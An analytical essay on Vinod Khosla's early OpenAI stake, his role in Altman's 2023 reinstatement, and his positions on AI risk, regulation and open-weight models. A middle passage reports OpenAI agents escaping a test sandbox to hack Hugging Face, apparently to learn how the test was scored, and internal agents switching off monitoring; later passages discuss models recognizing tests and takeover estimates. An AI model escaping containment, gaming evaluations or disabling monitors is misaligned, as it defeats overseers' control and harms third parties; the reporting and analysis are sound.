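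His short timelines came after the investment. In March 2023, four years later, he told Albergotti (2023), in *Vinod Khosla on how AI will 'free humanity'*, that AI would be able to do 80% of all jobs "in 25 years", or by 2048. By October he had cut that to a decade. In the March interview he also said of work like Altman's that "the probability of success almost doesn't matter", because an investor can lose no more than he puts in and the gain could be enormous. That is roughly the break-even argument, and it doesn't depend on when AI would succeed. He deserves a lot of credit for backing OpenAI when few others would, but the bet is weak evidence that he foresaw the timing.

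### What the stake is worth

OpenAI is now raising money at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered the target when investors showed too little interest, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The 2019 stake held by Khosla's firm is almost certainly worth far less than 5 percent of $1.25 trillion, which would be $62.5 billion, or 1,250 times his check.

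One reason is dilution. Each time a company issues new shares, existing holders own a smaller fraction of it. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced $110 billion of investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. The new investors got 110/840, or 13%, of the company, so anyone who had owned 5% would have dropped to 4.3%. OpenAI has had many such rounds since 2019.

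The cap on returns matters more, because under the original terms the stake could never pay more than $5 billion, or 0.4% of $1.25 trillion. In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and removed the limits on investors' returns. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft then held 27%, worth about $135 billion, and the nonprofit foundation held 26%. Employees and all the other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI has not published how it converted the first-round stakes into shares.

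Microsoft's share still allows a rough estimate, since it implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time. If the conversion gave Khosla's firm $5 billion of shares, it owned 1%, which the February round diluted to about 0.87%. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that would be worth nearly $11 billion, or more than 200 times the original investment. The true figure could be well above or below this, and most of the gain belongs to the investors in his fund. The gain is also only on paper until the shares can be sold, and OpenAI does not expect to go public before 2027. Even so, few venture investments have done as well.

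### November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Four directors made the decision: Sutskever, by then chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board had already lost some of its business members, including the investor Reid Hoffman, who left in March, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

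Khosla took Altman's side within a day, posting on X on November 18 that his firm wanted Altman back at OpenAI "but will back him in whatever he does next". This weakened the board's position, because Altman could credibly take OpenAI's staff to a new company. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft.

On November 20, while Altman was still out, Khosla published an opinion article in The Information. He blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members prioritize preventing AI catastrophes. Khosla mocked Toner's job title without naming her. He argued that founders should lead their companies because the benefits of good ones far outweigh the risks of bad ones. He also argued that free doctors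 and nearly free tutors for everyone were at stake.

Late on November 21, Altman and the board reached a deal for his return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair. On December 12, Khosla said that "misinformed board members" had been "applying the wrong religion" and that OpenAI was "much better off today than it was a month ago" (Robison, 2023, *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*).

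He stood to lose a great deal of money. OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which made a 5% stake worth $4.3 billion, close to the cap. If the staff had left, the stake could have become worthless, as Mathews (2023) pointed out in *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line*. The Information disclosed his investment alongside the article. He also conceded that his firm had invested without discussing the nonprofit board's authority over the company, because he was close enough to Altman not to expect trouble. "I probably should have worried about it," he said.

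### Did safety ideology drive the removal?

Some evidence supports Khosla's explanation. Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement. The Wall Street Journal reported that, days before the firing, executives in a Slack channel that included Sutskever had discussed how to end the company's associations with the movement. When executives warned that the firing could destroy OpenAI, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. The board also approached Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger. Khosla might reasonably see zeal in these actions, but OpenAI had told its investors in 2019 that it might put its mission ahead of their money.

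But Toner and McCauley had only two of the four votes. Neither Sutskever nor D'Angelo had comparable ties to effective altruism, and Sutskever did much to start the process of removing Altman. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, he testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

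In May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she published a paper he disliked. Safety appears in her account mainly as one of the subjects on which she thought Altman had misled the board.

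The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, Altman's firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI has not released the full report, and the directors who oversaw it joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. But they had little reason to protect the old board, so the finding that safety was not the cause is strong evidence against Khosla.

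His first claim is therefore mostly wrong. Concern for the mission probably helps explain why some directors were willing to risk the company once the staff had revolted, but it doesn't explain why all four had lost confidence in Altman.

### Was OpenAI better off?

Khosla was comparing OpenAI on December 12 with OpenAI a month earlier, when Altman was still in charge. The main change since then was the board, so he was in effect claiming that OpenAI was better off without the directors who had fired Altman.

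Khosla was right as far as investors were concerned. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $1.6 billion at the end of 2023 and had reached $50 billion by the autumn of 2026, up 77% in a year, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Its valuation has risen more than fourteenfold since the crisis. The new board was not responsible for all of this growth, since demand for AI grew everywhere, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by 1,127% over the same year. But a board like the old one might never have agreed to remove the cap on investors' returns.

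The nonprofit's position is harder to judge. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* described the outcome as rich men, including Khosla, stripping a charity of its power over a personnel decision they disliked. The foundation still formally controls the company, and its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. In return, it gave up its claim to all returns above the investors' caps, which would have been worth far more if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders hoped for.

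OpenAI's record on safety since then is poor. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led the team working on control of future superintelligent systems, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that about half of the staff working on long-term safety had left.

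In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

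California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and deceived the public about safety. He wants a court to make it change its practices and give up the profits from them. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in.

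No court has ruled on these allegations, and the old board might not have prevented the break-in either. According to Toner, the board struggled to get accurate safety information from the company it was supposed to control. But the incident undercuts Khosla's dismissal of the directors' concerns, because the company he said was much better off without them has since built agents that it could not confine to a test.

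## Existential risk, China and open models

Khosla has given many dates for when AI will do people's jobs but hardly any for superintelligence, AI whose abilities far exceed those of humans in nearly every field. He came closest in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, a September 2024 Khosla Ventures essay, where he wrote that "over the next decade", or by 2034, "we can significantly transcend human brain capacity". But the passage is about AI multiplying the expertise people can draw on, much as engines multiplied muscle power, so it isn't quite a forecast that machines will outthink us. He also said it was hard to predict how quickly AI would far exceed human intelligence. By March 2026, Lichtenberg reported, he expected AI to be able to do most jobs from about 2030, but he doesn't seem to have given a date for anything beyond that.

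### The asteroid and the "most significant threat"

At a Fortune conference in December 2023, Khosla said that sentient AI was about as likely to kill humanity as an asteroid was. Robison quoted him as calling the subject "sort of not worthy of a conversation to be honest" and saying the risk from China was "orders of magnitude" higher. Nine months later, he wrote in the essay that a "sentient, independent, malevolent AI" was probably the most significant threat AI poses. He also wrote that a "hard take-off", in which AI rapidly escapes human control, was a real possibility that "demands vigilance".

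His ranking of the dangers stayed the same, although this looks like a change of mind. Elsewhere in the essay he calls the danger "small" and "remote", mentions the asteroid again, and writes that "Falling behind is by far the largest danger that scares me." The two statements are consistent only if he counts defeat by China as a threat from China and not from AI.

He did come to think the subject deserved more attention. In August 2024 he told Rajvanshi (2024), in *Why Vinod Khosla Is All In on AI*, that national funding for university research should go mainly to safety. But he still disparaged people who worry about it, calling OpenAI's former directors "EA nuts" and "religious bigots" in the same interview. The American Bazaar reports that in a later post on X he called Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna "morons" for warning about AI.

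The asteroid comparison can be checked against the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000,000 from asteroids and comets and about 1 in 10 from AI that does not share our goals, which is 100,000 times as high. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

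There is reason to distrust the ratio, because Ord's figure for AI is a personal judgment, whereas astronomers have tracked nearly all of the largest asteroids near Earth. But other estimates also put the risk from AI far above the asteroid risk. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023, shortly before Khosla spoke. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI leads to extinction or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Only about 15% of the researchers they invited replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, were much more skeptical in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, which is still 3,800 times Ord's asteroid figure.

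Khosla was presumably speaking loosely when he made the comparison. A risk from China a thousand times greater than the risk from an asteroid would be 1 in 1,000, which hardly justifies the "wartime mobilization" he called for in the essay.

### The essay's arguments

Khosla first argues that there will be many AIs, which are unlikely to all turn against humanity at once. This would be more convincing if the AIs were independent of one another. Companies train their models with similar methods on much of the same text, so the models may share flaws, and a company that runs a million agents may be running a million copies of one model. Khosla also told Rajvanshi that the West would have only "a handful" of state-of-the-art models. He uses the same argument to dismiss fears that AI will manipulate voters, but then asks readers to imagine Xi Jinping's bots manipulating them.

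He takes a second argument from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that AI systems have no motives of their own and depend on people for their goals. That was a reasonable description of a chatbot in 2024, but it fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 much less well, because OpenAI had only given them a test and they chose the break-in themselves.

Khosla also claims that an AI clever enough to be dangerous must be clever enough to understand us. "Either AI is powerful enough to understand and follow our direction or it isn't," he wrote. He has a point against an older worry, that a machine would cause disaster by taking an instruction too literally, because current models are good at working out what people mean. But his sentence treats understanding directions and following them as one ability, and an embezzler can understand the company's rules and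 still break them. Khosla half concedes this in the next line, where he says that fully independent AI may pose larger risks, but he doesn't explain why an AI that understands an instruction would want to follow it.

Khosla argues that treaties are "pointless" because nobody can verify how a country uses AI, whereas the use of nuclear or biological weapons is obvious. He is right that it would be very hard to check what people do with a finished model. But arms control mostly deals with building weapons, and training a leading model takes a vast number of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centers that satellites can see. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips store occasional snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors would compare snapshots from a sample of chips with the developer's account of the training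 run. No rival states have tried this, and it would get harder if training needed fewer chips. Still, it is a serious proposal, and Khosla doesn't discuss anything like it. Biological weapons are also a poor example for him, because the 1972 treaty banning them has no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years.

Khosla's most emotive argument is about child deaths. He cites a study in The Lancet from about 20 years earlier, which found that better primary care could prevent 63% of them, or six million a year. He contrasts the certainty of those deaths with what he calls the "remote possibility" that sentient AI will kill as many people. But he is responding to fears of extinction, which would kill more than eight billion people. Even if delaying AI by a year led to six million more deaths, the delay would save more people than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction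 by more than about 1 in 1,400, without counting anyone not yet born. Khosla and his opponents disagree about whether a delay would cut the risk by that much, so the comparison with child deaths can't settle the question.

The six million figure is also out of date, as fewer than five million children under five now die each year from all causes. Slowing the development of more powerful models would not remove existing ones, including the kind that helped clinicians in Nairobi make fewer errors. Many of the children in the Lancet study needed vaccines, bed nets and clean water more than a better diagnosis.

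Khosla expects the country that leads in AI over the next two decades to supply the rest of the world with the technology, including free AI doctors and tutors, and to spread its political values with it. He adds that a China in decline would be more desperate and therefore more dangerous. The best version of this argument is that AI could make authoritarian rule permanent by giving a government surveillance and enforcement that no longer depend on people who might refuse orders. By Ord's definition, that would also be an existential catastrophe. Khosla only hints at this argument, and he assumes that whoever wins the race will control the AI it builds. If that assumption is wrong, an American victory would protect nobody, and rushing to win would make losing control more likely.

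### Russell and Christiano

Khosla cites two well-known safety researchers as evidence that the problem is manageable, and both are far more worried than a reader of the essay would guess. He credits Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, with showing that AI can be controlled if it is built to be uncertain about its objectives and to keep seeking human approval. Russell does propose this in *Human Compatible* (2019), but as a replacement for the way the field builds AI, which he considers fundamentally mistaken. Developers have not adopted his design for today's leading models. In 2023 Russell signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He also signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, the very analogy that Khosla calls "somewhat misplaced". (Altman signed the statement as well.)

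In the essay, Khosla cites Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, as saying that problems of alignment, or getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, "are not unsolvable". Christiano does think alignment is solvable, and he helped develop the method Khosla mentions as progress, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings. Khosla's summary is accurate, but it omits Christiano's estimates of the risk, which matter most for Khosla's argument. In April 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%.

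### Research, off switches and regulation

Khosla wants the US government to spend more on safety research and universities to devote a substantial portion of their research to it. He would also require features like "off switches" after appropriate research and testing. He opposes aggressive regulation and favors "no regulation before its time", but he accepts some rules, such as the off-switch requirement. He told Rajvanshi that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which made developers of the largest models share their safety test results with the government, was "reasonably balanced". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

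Within three weeks of the essay, Khosla raised a more practical objection. He said in *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact* (Albergotti, 2024) that governments can't pay for engineers good enough to keep up, and can't change policy every six months as companies do. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against asking companies to test their models and report what they find.

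Khosla had just had a chance to support a legal requirement for an off switch. California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to be able to completely shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill aimed to prevent AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure and the development of chemical, nuclear or biological weapons, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it nine days after Khosla's essay came out. Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and Wiener called the veto a "missed opportunity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

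At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference that autumn, Khosla called Wiener "clueless" about AI's dangers to national security and said a state legislator lacked the expertise to handle global risks. Wiener called this arrogant and said he had worked with experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, according to Founders' Daily Briefing's *Khosla attacks AI Bill Author*. Khosla's complaint that states are the wrong level of government to handle these risks is reasonable, but he also thought the federal government couldn't keep up, and he has not said who should enforce the off switches.

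His case against regulation depends heavily on researchers solving alignment in time, and he wrote that safety research was already addressing the control problem. Two years later, the evidence is less comforting. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to detect. It listed among the limits of its analysis the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believes.

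METR examined that argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not ask for any redactions.

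Reassurance of this kind becomes outdated as models improve. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the same generation of models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Khosla gave researchers until about 2034 to open the "black box", so he could still be right. But he was too confident about how well that work was going, and his case for racing ahead depends on it going well.

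### The argument with Andreessen

Khosla's fear of China also led him to oppose making the best AI models open. An open-weight model, often loosely called open source, is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The dispute became public over a weekend in March 2024, just after Elon Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. Khosla posted on X that the suit felt like "a bit of sour grapes" (Newcomer, 2024, *New Partners at Khosla Ventures + Vinod Khosla Scraps on X*). In another post he called the lawsuits a distraction from reaching artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as a person.

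Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, responded by accusing Khosla of "lobbying to ban open source". *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reproduced much of the exchange that followed. Khosla asked, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" and added that AI was more serious for national security than the bomb had been.

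Andreessen rejected the analogy, arguing that AI was math, not a nuclear weapon, and that big companies, small ones and open-source developers should all be free to pursue it. He first described what the analogy would imply. If AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, he wrote, OpenAI should have security vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. Instead it had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". China could bribe the cleaners to plug in USB sticks, and he assumed it was already getting "nightly downloads" of everything the American labs produced. He then called every part of this scenario absurd.

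He had found the weak point in Khosla's argument, because the Manhattan Project was closed and Soviet spies still stole the design of the plutonium bomb. Secrecy without security doesn't keep much from a determined state. Khosla accepted this point and agreed that the government should provide and require cyber protection for the most advanced AI. But he would not agree to slow that AI down, because he thought enemy states were the far bigger danger.

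The other argument was about motives. LeCun complained that people were lobbying governments to limit open-source AI, some by invoking security and others "the fantasy of existential risk". Critics of such limits suspected that the leading companies wanted to shut out competitors. Khosla's firm owned part of OpenAI, so he stood to gain from restrictions. But Andreessen's firm had invested in Mistral, a French company that releases open models, and LeCun's employer was giving its models away. Each man's position matched his investments or his job, so their motives don't help much in deciding who was right.

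Khosla repeated the comparison at the Hill & Valley Forum in May 2024, in a session that the podcast Upstream published, and again that December, when he spoke to Joaquin (2024) in *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*. By October, though, he had narrowed his demand, telling Albergotti that the US should forbid the open release of models, "but only state-of-the-art models". Sun Microsystems had helped to popularize open-source software, so he was hardly opposed to it in general.

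### What happened to open models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public one. Khosla suggested on X that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's technology, since the two models made the same mistakes. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. If so, a rival could learn from the answers OpenAI's product gave to paying customers, even though the weights were secret.

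Chinese companies have led in open models since then. By March 2026, models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax were approaching the best American systems, and Airbnb was running its customer service chatbot on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president* (Gordon, 2026). *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) reported that Chinese companies released three more models in two months that summer, all nearly as powerful as the American leaders and far cheaper. Such competition could turn advanced AI into a low-margin business, which would be bad for both Khosla's investment in OpenAI and the foreign policy he favors.

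One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, topped coding leaderboards within a day of its release in July. According to Constantin's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks responded by warning about American regulation, while Khosla blamed American immigration policy. Khosla's explanation is plausible, since the US has long relied on foreign-born researchers, but it implies that China's progress had causes that a ban on American open models would not have affected. A South China Morning Post editorial, *US aims to dominate AI but China's open-source approach is unstoppable* (2026), interpreted US threats of sanctions as a sign of fear.

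American policy has mostly matched Andreessen's position. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights for the time being, and a year later the Trump administration encouraged companies to release them in its AI Action Plan. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Neither was its best model, so even Khosla's rule would have allowed them. Khosla told Fortune in March 2026 that he "mostly" agreed with Trump's approach to AI, and didn't name open models as an exception.

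On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open models by American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The Record covered it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. They warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

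Khosla was right that the US and China would compete for influence through AI, and the chairs share his alarm. But his remedy of keeping the best models closed looks mistaken by his own standard. He argued that power would go to whoever supplied the world with AI, and a country that closes its best models leaves the market for free ones to its rival. Andreessen was closer to the truth about competition. His claim of "nightly downloads" remains unproven, though, and it fits poorly with the fact that Chinese labs have mostly stayed some months behind.

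Andreessen's claim that AI is only math looks less convincing now, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The off switches Khosla wanted to require would not work on a downloaded model either, since anyone running a copy could remove them. The American open models the House chairs want would have the same problem.
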